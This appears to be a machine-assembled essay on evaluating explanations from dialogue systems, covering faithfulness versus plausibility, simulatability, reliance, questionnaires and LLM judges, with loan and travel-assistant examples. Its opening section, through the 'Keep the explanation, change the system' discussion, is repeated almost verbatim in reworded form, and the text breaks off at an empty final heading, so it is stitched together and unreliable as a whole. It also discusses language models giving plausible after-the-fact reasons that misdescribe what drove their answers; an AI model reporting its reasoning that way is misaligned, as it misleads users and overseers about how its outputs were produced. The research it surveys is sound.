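# Evaluating explanations in dialogue systems: whether they help users and whether they reflect what the model computed

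## What a dialogue system explains and what can be asked of its explanation

A dialogue system is a computer program that people use by talking or typing to it in everyday language. Examples include customer-service bots and chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Chat assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a text piece by piece. People ask dialogue systems for reasons as well as answers, such as why a bank refused a loan or why the system recommended one holiday town over another. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to make an AI system's output understandable to people, and some of these methods now deliver explanations through conversation.

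Dialogue systems give two kinds of explanation. A conversational explainer is a chat interface that answers questions about a separate predictive model, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, by calling an explanation method and putting the result into words. In a self-explanation, a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Evaluating either kind requires finding out whether the explanation helps the user and whether it describes what the model actually computed. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, which causes most of the difficulty in evaluating explanations.

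### Two conversations

A loan applicant asks a bank's chat system why the bank rejected the application. The system replies that the missing credit history counted most against it, followed by the size of the loan. The applicant asks what would have changed the outcome, and the system answers that the bank would have approved a smaller loan.

The wording is invented, but *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences* (2022) lists nearly the same two questions for a loan applicant who knows nothing about AI. The chat program took no part in the decision. A classifier did that, a model that sorts each application into "approved" or "rejected", and the chat program has to find out about it by running something. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built an explainer of this sort for a classifier with eleven input features, and each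 type of question in it triggers a different method:

- A question about the most important features calls SHAP, which gives every feature a share of the credit or blame for the prediction.
- A question about the smallest change that would flip the prediction calls MACE, which returns that change.
- A question about how one feature works in general brings up a chart of the prediction as that feature varies.
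- The user can also edit the applicant's profile and see what the classifier makes of the new one.

The other conversation comes from Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*. David is planning a weekend trip and has told a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has little money and is bringing a child. The assistant recommends a destination. When he asks why, it says it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned the child and the outdoors. The same language model wrote both the recommendation and the reason, and no explanation method ran in between. Mathur and Desai point out that David cannot tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards.

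In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) list several forms of self-explanation: step-by-step reasoning text (often called chain of thought), a selection of the input words that mattered most, and a statement of how a different input would change the answer.

### Why a dialogue at all

Most XAI methods produce a one-off chart or list and leave the reader to interpret it. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who used such output in their work, 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers. Twenty-five disliked that they could not converse with the explanation, 24 that they could not follow up on it, and 23 that they could not ask their own questions. These complaints are evidence of demand for dialogue among a small group who already used the tools, but they leave open whether dialogue would help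 them. Twenty-four also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was. Although all 26 used LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for explaining single predictions, only 11 understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method.

An older argument draws on how people explain things to each other. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, coded 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court transcripts, online question-and-answer sessions and chatbot logs. In these dialogues, someone asks a question, gets an explanation, acknowledges or disputes it, and asks again. Argument was a regular part of most of the human conversations but hardly occurred in those with chatbots, which could not have sustained it at the time.

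People also need different things from an explanation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) observes that a dashboard of explanation charts works only for users who can match a question to the right chart, which clinicians without training in machine learning often can't do. Mathur and Desai go further and treat the whole exchange, rather than any single message, as the unit of explanation. In one of their scenarios, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times, but repeating it doesn't help because she is misreading which term to isolate.

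### What to ask of an explanation

Suppose a loan officer deciding whether to follow the classifier's rejection reads the explanation from the first conversation, which lists missing credit history first and loan size second. Researchers mean at least five different things when they call such an explanation good.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately the explanation describes what determined the model's output. The officer's explanation is faithful to the extent that the missing credit history weighed most in the classifier's calculation, followed by loan size.

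**Plausibility** is how convincing or reasonable the explanation looks to a person. A missing credit history is the kind of reason a banker would give, so this explanation is plausible even if nobody has examined the classifier.

**Simulatability** is how well an observer who has seen the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. For example, if the same applicant asked for half the money, a useful explanation by this measure would let the loan officer predict the classifier's decision more reliably than a colleague who hadn't read it.

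**Helpfulness** is a measured gain in the user's understanding, decisions or predictions. Feeling helped doesn't count. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other.

**Appropriate reliance** means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. To measure reliance, He and colleagues had participants judge each loan application alone, then showed them the classifier's advice with its explanation and let them change their minds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sorts the possible outcomes by whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision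 were each correct. These outcomes give two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer against wrong advice. Both rates are needed because someone who always agrees with the system gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer, even if the model's reasons are wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes such a description from a sound argument for the answer. If the classifier rejected the applicant because of a data-entry error, a faithful explanation will sound absurd, but the officer needs to hear it.

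In US lending, faithfulness is also a legal requirement. Creditors who refuse an application must send the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rule, which requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so it is not enough for a reason to satisfy the applicant.

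### Where an explanation can go wrong

Between the classifier's calculation and what the loan officer ends up believing there are three links, and each can break on its own.

Explanation methods such as SHAP approximate the model, and they build in choices that the reader never sees. One version that Shanklin and colleagues examine starts from an approved customer's profile and replaces its values with the applicant's, one factor at a time. It averages each factor's effect on the score over every possible order of replacement. Starting from a different approved customer can change the effect attributed to each factor, even though the classifier is the same.

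Next, the chat interface turns the method's output into words. If the method gave the credit history a share of 0.23 and the loan size 0.20, the reply "The bank refused because of your credit history" would be misleading, because the two shares are almost equal. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reply. They use the term "response-to-tool faithfulness" for whether the reply preserves what the method returned and adds nothing unsupported. They stress that this doesn't test any earlier step, so a chat interface that accurately reported the output of a broken explanation method would get full marks.

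Finally, the user has to form a belief from the explanation's words. Schuff and colleagues adopt the psychologist Denis Hilton's distinction between finding the causes of an event and presenting them to someone. The presentation can fail even when the causes have been found. They cite their earlier experiment on heat maps, which colour the words of a text by importance. Readers' interpretations depended partly on factors unrelated to importance, such as word length.

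It matters which of these links an evaluation covers. When a language model writes the explanation of another model's credit decision, the explanation must be accurate about the model that made the decision. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) takes the same position and treats both the language model's internal computation and the internal coherence of its text as irrelevant.

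In a self-explanation, the first two links become one step. David's assistant wrote its explanation without first querying a method, so there is no intermediate output to compare its words with. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) offers a definition of faithfulness that fits this case, based on the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. The assistant named the child and the outdoors. If David's tight budget drove the recommendation, the explanation left out the main influence, and if the assistant would have recommended the same town to a childless couple, it cited the child even though the child had no influence.

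Training encourages language models to give plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee that those explanations are faithful to what the model computed. Agarwal and colleagues trace the fluency of self-explanations to training on human text and then on human feedback, both of which reward the kinds of reasons people give. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made a similar point about an earlier design, in which a separate text generator learned to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people.

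### Keep the explanation, change the system

Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation's faithfulness is separate from how convincing it is. Their argument starts with a system whose explanation is both faithful and convincing to the user. If that system is replaced with one that reaches its decisions differently but gives the same explanation, the user will find the explanation just as convincing. But it will no longer be faithful, because it describes a process the new system doesn't use.

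In the loan case, the new classifier might refuse the same applicant because of the postcode while the screen still shows "missing credit history". The officer would not notice the change. Readers who see only the text and the verdict therefore cannot detect the swap when they rate the explanation, no matter how many or how expert they are.

The argument shows that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, but not how often they do. They might still rise together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two across the language models it tested, with larger models tending to do better on both. However, the sample of models was small, as the paper warns, and another language model, GPT-4o, rated plausibility. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), by contrast, training techniques that made a classifier's explanations more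 plausible improved their fidelity to the model less consistently, and one technique that made the classifier more robust could lower that fidelity. I don't think these results contradict each other, because plausibility and faithfulness can be loosely correlated across models even if many individual explanations are plausible but unfaithful.

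## What a dialogue system explains and what can be asked of its explanation

A dialogue system is a computer program that people use by talking or typing to it in everyday language. Examples include customer-service bots and chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Chat assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a text piece by piece. People ask dialogue systems for reasons as well as answers, such as why a bank refused a loan or why the system suggested one holiday town and not another. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to make the output of an AI system understandable to people, and some of these methods now explain through conversation.

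A dialogue system can explain another model's predictions or its own answers. A conversational explainer is a chat interface that answers questions about a separate predictive model, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, by calling an explanation method and putting the result into words. In a self-explanation, a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Evaluators of either kind must check whether the explanation helps the reader and whether it describes what the model computed. An explanation can do one without the other, which causes most of the difficulty in evaluating it.

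### Two conversations

A loan applicant asks a bank's chat interface why the bank rejected the application. The explainer replies that the missing credit history counted most against it, followed by the size of the loan. The applicant asks what would have changed the outcome, and the explainer answers that the bank would have approved a smaller loan.

This exchange is an invention, but *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences* (2022) lists nearly the same two questions for a loan applicant who knows nothing about AI. The chat program took no part in the decision. A classifier did that, a model that sorts each application into "approved" or "rejected", and the chat program has to run something to find out about it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built an explainer of this sort for a classifier with eleven input features.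 Different questions trigger different methods in it:

- A question about the most important features calls SHAP, which gives every feature a share of the credit or blame for the prediction.
- A question about the smallest change that would flip the prediction calls MACE, which returns that change.
- A question about how one feature works in general brings up a chart of the prediction as that feature varies.
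- The user can also edit the applicant's profile and see what the classifier predicts for the new one.

The other conversation comes from Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*. David is planning a weekend trip and has told a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, is on a budget and is bringing a child. The assistant recommends a destination. When he asks why, it answers that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned the child and the outdoors. The same language model wrote both the recommendation and the reason, without using a separate explanation method. Mathur and Desai point out that David cannot tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards.

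*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) lists three forms of self-explanation: step-by-step reasoning text (chain of thought), a selection of the input words that mattered most, and a statement of how the answer would change if the input changed.

### Why a dialogue at all

Most XAI methods produce a one-off chart or list and leave the reader to interpret it. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who used such output in their work, 14 of them doctors and 12 policy researchers. Twenty-five disliked that they could not converse with the explanation, 24 that they could not follow up on it, and 23 that they could not ask their own questions. These are the stated wishes of a small group who already used the tools, so they show demand for dialogue but not whether it would help. Twenty-four of the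 26 also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was. Although all of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain single predictions, only 11 understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method.

An older argument comes from how people explain things to each other. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018) coded 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court transcripts, online question-and-answer sessions and chatbot logs. The dialogues repeat a cycle in which someone asks a question, gets an explanation, and acknowledges or disputes it before asking again. Argument was a regular part of most of the human conversations but rare in those with chatbots, which could not sustain an argument at the time.

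People also need different things from an explanation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) observes that a dashboard of explanation charts works only for users who can match a question to the right chart, which is hard for clinicians without training in machine learning. Mathur and Desai go further and treat the whole exchange, rather than any single message, as the unit of explanation. In one of their scenarios, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times, but repeating it doesn't help because she is misreading which term to isolate.

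### What to ask of an explanation

Suppose a loan officer is deciding whether to follow the classifier's rejection and reads the explanation from the loan conversation, which lists missing credit history first and loan size second. Researchers who call this explanation good may mean any of five things.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output. The officer's explanation is faithful to the extent that the missing credit history weighed most in the classifier's calculation, followed by loan size. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable an explanation looks to a person. A missing credit history is the kind of reason a banker would give, so the explanation is plausible even if nobody has examined the classifier.

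An explanation may also help its reader predict the model's output on other inputs. Simulatability is how well an observer can do this after seeing the explanation. One way to test it is to ask the officer what the classifier would decide if the same applicant requested half the money, and check whether the officer predicts this more reliably than a colleague who never read the explanation.

Helpfulness is a measured gain in the user's understanding, decisions or predictions, not a feeling of being helped. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other.

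The last of the five, appropriate reliance, means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. To measure appropriate reliance, He and colleagues had participants judge each loan application alone, then showed them the classifier's advice and let them change their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sorts the outcomes by whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were correct, which gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both rates are needed because someone who always agrees with the system gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

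An explanation can be faithful without being right about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes a description of how the model reached its answer from a sound argument for that answer. If the classifier rejected the applicant because of a data-entry error, a faithful explanation should give that error as the reason, and the officer needs to hear it even though it sounds absurd.

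In lending, faithfulness is also a legal matter. Creditors in the United States who refuse an application must give the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a reason that merely satisfies the applicant is not enough.

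### Where an explanation can go wrong

Between the classifier's calculation and what the loan officer ends up believing there are three links, and each can break on its own.

The first link in the chain is from the model to the explanation method, and methods such as SHAP build in choices that the reader never sees. One version that Shanklin and colleagues examine starts from an approved customer's profile and replaces its values with the applicant's, one factor at a time. It then averages each factor's effect on the score over every possible order of replacement. Using a different approved customer as the reference can change these averages, even when the classifier stays the same.

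Next, the chat interface turns the method's output into words. If the method gave credit history a share of 0.23 and loan size 0.20, "The bank refused because of your credit history" is misleading, because the two factors were nearly tied. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this step in *SimXAI*. They use the term response-to-tool faithfulness for whether the reply preserves what the method returned and adds nothing unsupported, and they stress that it does not test any earlier step. A chat interface that accurately reported the output of a broken explanation method would therefore get a perfect score.

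Finally, the user has to form a belief from the words of the explanation. Schuff and colleagues borrow a distinction from Denis Hilton's work on explanation as conversation, between finding the causes of an event and presenting them to someone. The presentation can fail even when the causes have been found. They cite an earlier experiment on heat maps, which colour the words of a text by importance. Readers' interpretations depended partly on features unrelated to importance, such as word length.

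When a language model explains a credit decision made by another model, the explanation must be accurate about the model that made the decision. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating the language model's internal computation as irrelevant and the internal coherence of its text as a matter of plausibility.

In a self-explanation, the first two links happen in one step. David's assistant did not query a method and then report the result, so there is no intermediate output to check its words against. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) offers a definition that suits this case, based on the difference between the set of concepts the explanation implies were influential and the set that truly were. The assistant named the child and the outdoors. If David's tight budget drove the recommendation, the explanation left out the main influence. If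 the assistant would have recommended the same place to a childless couple, the explanation named a concept that had no influence.

Nothing in how language models learn to write ensures that the reasons they state match the reasons behind their answers. Agarwal and colleagues trace the persuasiveness of self-explanations to training on human text and then on human feedback, which teaches a model to give the kind of reasons people give. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had made a similar point about an earlier design, in which a separate text generator learned from example explanations to explain a model's decisions. Such training aims at plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

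### Keep the explanation, change the system

Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation's faithfulness is separate from how convincing it is. They consider a system whose explanation is faithful and convinces the user. If we replace the system with one that reaches its decisions differently but keep the same explanation, the user will find it just as convincing. But it will no longer be faithful, because it describes how the old system reached its decisions.

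In the loan case, the new classifier might refuse the same applicant because of the postcode while the screen still shows "missing credit history". The officer would see no difference. Ratings from readers who have only the text and the verdict therefore could not reveal the swap, no matter how many readers there are or how expert they are.

The argument proves that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, but not how often they do. They might still rise together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two across the language models it tested, but the paper cautions that the sample of models was small, and the plausibility ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o. By contrast, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training techniques that made a classifier's explanations more plausible improved their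 fidelity to the model less consistently, and that a technique that made the classifier more robust could lower this fidelity. The two results are compatible because a loose correlation across models still allows many individual explanations to be plausible but false.

An explanation can also help users without being faithful to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they believe the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the silly ones, yet the highlights misdescribe the model every time. They help only because they indicate whether the answer is right, and any correlation between plausibility and correctness, however slight, would have the same effect. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness.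 An explanation can also be faithful without helping. Mathur and Desai describe a 72-year-old woman who asks her health app what it flagged as worrying and receives accurate figures on fatigue, blood pressure and missed medication. She reads them twice but never raises them with her doctor.

Simulatability is closer to faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. Such a test could catch the swap, since an officer who trusts "missing credit history" will start to mispredict the postcode classifier. It would miss a replacement that reasons differently but gives the same verdict on every application tested. Much faithfulness testing rules this case out by assuming, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if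 they reason the same way. That assumption is false for ordinary software, where two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps, and there seems to be no reason it should hold strictly for neural networks.

### Degrees, and the lack of an answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it must differ from what the model does. With enough searching, such an input can be found for any method, so a yes-or-no test would reject them all. They call for a graded measure that can establish when an explanation is faithful enough to use, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. For example, a method for explaining loan decisions might be faithful enough for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones.

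*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds the condition that the check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Randomising the weights is an experimental version of the system swap, and an explanation that stays the same afterwards is not about the model.

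A model's calculation is a very long series of numerical operations, and no list of its "reasons" exists to check an explanation against. Asking people to judge faithfulness doesn't solve this problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use proxies, measuring something observable that should accompany faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all existing metrics as proxies, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single metric is enough across tasks and applications.

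Proxies can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for several common ones, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both measure the drop in s(x), the model's score in favour of its decision on input x. Sufficiency is the drop when only the features named in the explanation remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so a large drop is good.

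Testing a factor alone and testing the effect of removing it can rank factors differently. In a made-up example, a loan applicant has a refusal score of 0.90, based on no credit history, a large loan and a low income. The missing credit history alone gives a score of 0.70, and the large loan alone gives 0.50. But removing the credit factor lowers the full score only to 0.85, because a large loan on a low income is a bad combination, while removing the large loan lowers it to 0.70.

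| Explanation names | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing credit history | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Large loan | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

The credit history scores higher on sufficiency and the loan scores higher on comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete instruction until someone settles what the explanation means. A bare list of features can mean that these features are enough on their own to produce the decision, or that the decision depends on them. Which meaning matters depends on what the reader wants to do. If the bank refuses every score above 0.75, an applicant who builds up a credit history will be refused again, but one who asks for a smaller loan will get it.

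## What users and automated judges say about explanations

The simplest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people what they think of it, usually with a questionnaire. Some researchers now have a language model rate the explanation instead. Both methods can show how plausible and satisfying an explanation seems, but not whether it is faithful to what the model computed.

### From opinions to a score

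In a typical questionnaire, users rate how strongly they agree with each of several statements. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) gives seven statements for measuring explanation satisfaction, defined as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. One is "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". Others concern detail, completeness and usefulness for the user's goals. Answers range from 1 to 5, and the usual score is their average.

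None of the seven statements is about whether the explanation is accurate. The closest is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the software is, which concerns the classifier's error rate. According to the same review, people may report satisfaction even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jian and colleagues built a widely cited trust scale in 2000. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, looked for clusters among them, and wrote statements to match. When people fill in such a scale can affect their answers. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants answered a series of questions with a virtual agent's help, saw the correct answer after each one, and completed the trust survey at the end. By then they had a good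 idea of how often the agent was right, so their trust may reflect its accuracy as much as its explanations.

Most scales for rating explanations were designed for a single explanation. Wijekoon and colleagues developed one for a whole conversation. They pooled 33 items from four existing instruments, added seven about interaction and edited the list down to 32 before testing it. Their scale covers learning, utility (help with the task), fulfilment (support for the user's goals in seeking an explanation) and engagement.

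Chatbot usability scales are broader still. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, collected 1,292 questionnaires from 209 people who tried customer-service chatbots from a pool of 26. They shortened an earlier 15-item scale to the 11-item BUS-11. Its items include "The chatbot was able to keep track of context" and "My waiting time for a response from the chatbot was short". No item covers whether the chatbot gave reasons. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's items and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. An answer of 5 means strong agreement in the published 15-item version but strong disagreement in the 11-item one.

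Participants didn't have to complete a task before rating the chatbot. For example, one task was to find the price of storing luggage in New York using the chatbot of Amtrak, the US passenger railway. The instructions let participants start the questionnaire once they had seen enough to judge the chatbot, even if they hadn't found the price.

Borsci and colleagues also point out that a consistent scale may mainly measure how easily a person is pleased rather than how well the chatbot pleases people, which is what designers want to know. When they repeated the analysis with chatbots instead of people as the units, the statistical model fitted much worse. One index of error rose to 0.27, against a target below 0.07. They attribute the poor fit to the small number of chatbots, but it makes the scale's ability to tell good chatbots from bad ones less certain than its alpha suggests.

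Instead of using a rating scale, researchers can show people two explanations of the same answer, ask which is better, and score each explanation by the share of comparisons it wins. Pairwise preference removes the difference between harsh and generous raters, but one explanation can win even when both are false. The preferred explanation also may not be more helpful, as Buçinca and colleagues found with their two decision aids.

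### Better ratings for reasons that came afterwards

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainability on Trust and Acceptance of Conversational Agents*, Joshi, Graefe and colleagues (2024) gave each of 60 people a vacation-planning chatbot with either low or high explainability. The explanations significantly affected users' understanding, trust and acceptance, and users trusted and accepted the high-explainability version more. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person did the work of the software, which lets researchers test an explanation style before the system is built. It also means the trust cannot have come from an accurate account of a model's computation.

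A study of film recommendations separates ratings from faithfulness even more clearly. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable Conversational Recommender Systems*, proposed ten perspectives for judging the explanations of a system that recommends things in conversation:

- Effectiveness, efficiency and persuasiveness concern the user's decision: whether the explanation makes it better, faster or more likely to go the system's way.
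- Satisfaction and trust concern the user's attitude to the system.
- Transparency is whether the explanation shows how the system works, and scrutability is whether users can see how it used their preferences.
- Representativeness, reasonability and coherence concern the text: whether it fits the film, makes logical sense and suits the conversation.

Guo and colleagues turned these into a 13-question form. More than 20 participants applied it to 50 dialogues from each of five existing datasets, scoring each perspective from 1 to 3 and overall quality from 1 to 5. The dialogues in ReDial, a widely used English dataset, scored lowest overall. More than 30 people then rewrote ReDial's weak replies, looking up plots and reviews and adding a clear reason for each recommendation. The resulting dataset, E-ReDial, contains 756 dialogues with 2,058 rewritten explanations.

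| Perspective | ReDial | E-ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (1–3) | 1.79 | 2.97 |
| Scrutability (1–3) | 1.69 | 2.95 |
| Trust (1–3) | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Overall (1–5) | 2.06 | 4.04 |

The rewriters wrote reasons for film recommendations that someone else had already made, and the transparency score still came close to the maximum.

Annotators also gave high transparency scores to machine-written explanations. Guo and colleagues gave several language models a conversation and the title of the film to recommend, and asked for a reply. Three annotators rated the replies for 30 dialogues. T5, a small model trained on E-ReDial, scored 2.97 out of 3 for transparency, although it had no part in choosing the film and so its reasons could not describe how the film was chosen. One of its replies wrongly described Spider-Man as a mutant who must lead his people and confront a challenger from his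 country's past.

These raters were also reading other people's conversations. Guo and colleagues list behavioural measures for some of their perspectives, such as how long users take to decide and how often they accept a recommendation. An annotator's opinion of whether an explanation is persuasive is a weaker substitute for these measures.

### Ratings next to a task

Researchers can learn more from ratings if they also test performance, as He and colleagues and SimXAI did. For *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people with no background in XAI research and showed them explanations of image classifiers. Each explanation used one of four methods (LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients) to mark the parts of a picture that mattered most to the prediction. A third of the participants then discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers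 trained for this purpose. Another third talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general model underlying EMCEE, and the rest reread the material for 15 minutes.

Before and after this session, participants answered 13 questions on a seven-point scale about their understanding, the explanations' usefulness and ease of use, their intention to use such explanations, and trust. For some items, such as "I become confused when I use the explanation information", agreement is unfavorable, so their scores need reversing before averaging.

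Participants also had to choose which of three classifiers would be most accurate on new images, after seeing the classifiers give identical answers on five images with different explanations. Averaged over the four methods, the EMCEE group improved from 46% to 67% correct, the LLaVA group from 46% to 54%, and the readers from 45% to 47%. Trust rose by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0 points respectively. EMCEE did better than LLaVA on both the ratings and this task.

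They agreed much less about the explanation methods. The table gives the scores from before the session, averaged over the three groups.

| Method | Chose the best classifier | Own understanding (1–7) | Usefulness (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| SHAP | 47% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| LIME | 36% | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

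Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People with LIME explanations did about that well, but rated their own understanding slightly higher than people with Grad-CAM explanations, who were right more than twice as often. Each row is based on about 15 people, and each method had its own set of images, so harder images may explain some of the gap in performance. Still, someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME were about equally clear.

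The task measures comprehension but not faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations don't always reflect how a classifier works. They chose images on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so that a participant who understood the explanations could find the right answer. With those images, a participant could also pass by picking the most plausible explanation.

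Raters can check some claims in an explanation against outside knowledge, such as how SHAP works, but they can't look up why a classifier labeled a particular photograph as a leopard. Three annotators marked 30 of each chatbot's answers as factually correct or not. Averaged over three types of question, LLaVA was right 72% of the time, and EMCEE, the chatbot that raised trust the most, was still right only 83% of the time.

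### Language models as judges and as users

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for automatic substitutes. Older substitutes, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words a reply shares with a human-written answer. EMCEE beat LLaVA by 81.6% on BLEU, but Zhang and colleagues caution that high overlap doesn't guarantee users will understand the reply.

A newer substitute is the LLM judge, a language model that rates the explanation, sometimes with another model playing the user. Kalo and Guha (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, used both. Their chatbot explains a program that learns to describe a category from examples, such as actors who have and haven't won an Oscar. They prompted a language model to play six users, including an AI engineer, a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic", and to question the chatbot for three turns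 about each of ten such descriptions. A separate model then scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria:

- clarity and structure
- depth and completeness
- correctness and fidelity
- relevance and focus
- appropriateness for the persona
- transparency
- engagement and intuition

Across the six personas, average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and fidelity, and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. "Fidelity" here means that the explanation stays true to the user's query and its context. This measure compares pieces of text, so an explanation can score a perfect 5 and still be wrong about what the learning program computed.

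Kalo and Guha did not compare these scores with human ratings. They cite earlier work that found high agreement between LLM judges and human experts on multi-turn dialogues, along with criticism that such correlations may not make a model a viable proxy for people. High agreement on dialogues in general would not show that LLM judges can stand in for people on explanations, where human raters don't always agree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. For transparency, Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 1.00 on one dataset and 0.54 on another. Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed more on factual correctness (0.68 on a related measure) than on understandability (0.57). Human ratings probably give an LLM judge the least stable standard on criteria like understandability, which depend on the reader.

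A model playing a curious citizen can ask the questions a citizen would, but this doesn't show whether a real citizen would learn anything from the answers. Kalo and Guha say their personas indicate a role and don't necessarily represent human behaviour.

Even an LLM judge that matched people perfectly would only be a cheaper source of human opinion, because it would have no more access to the model's computation than people do. If a language model instead uses an explanation to predict another model's answers, its predictions can be checked against those answers and found wrong.

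### Why satisfaction still matters

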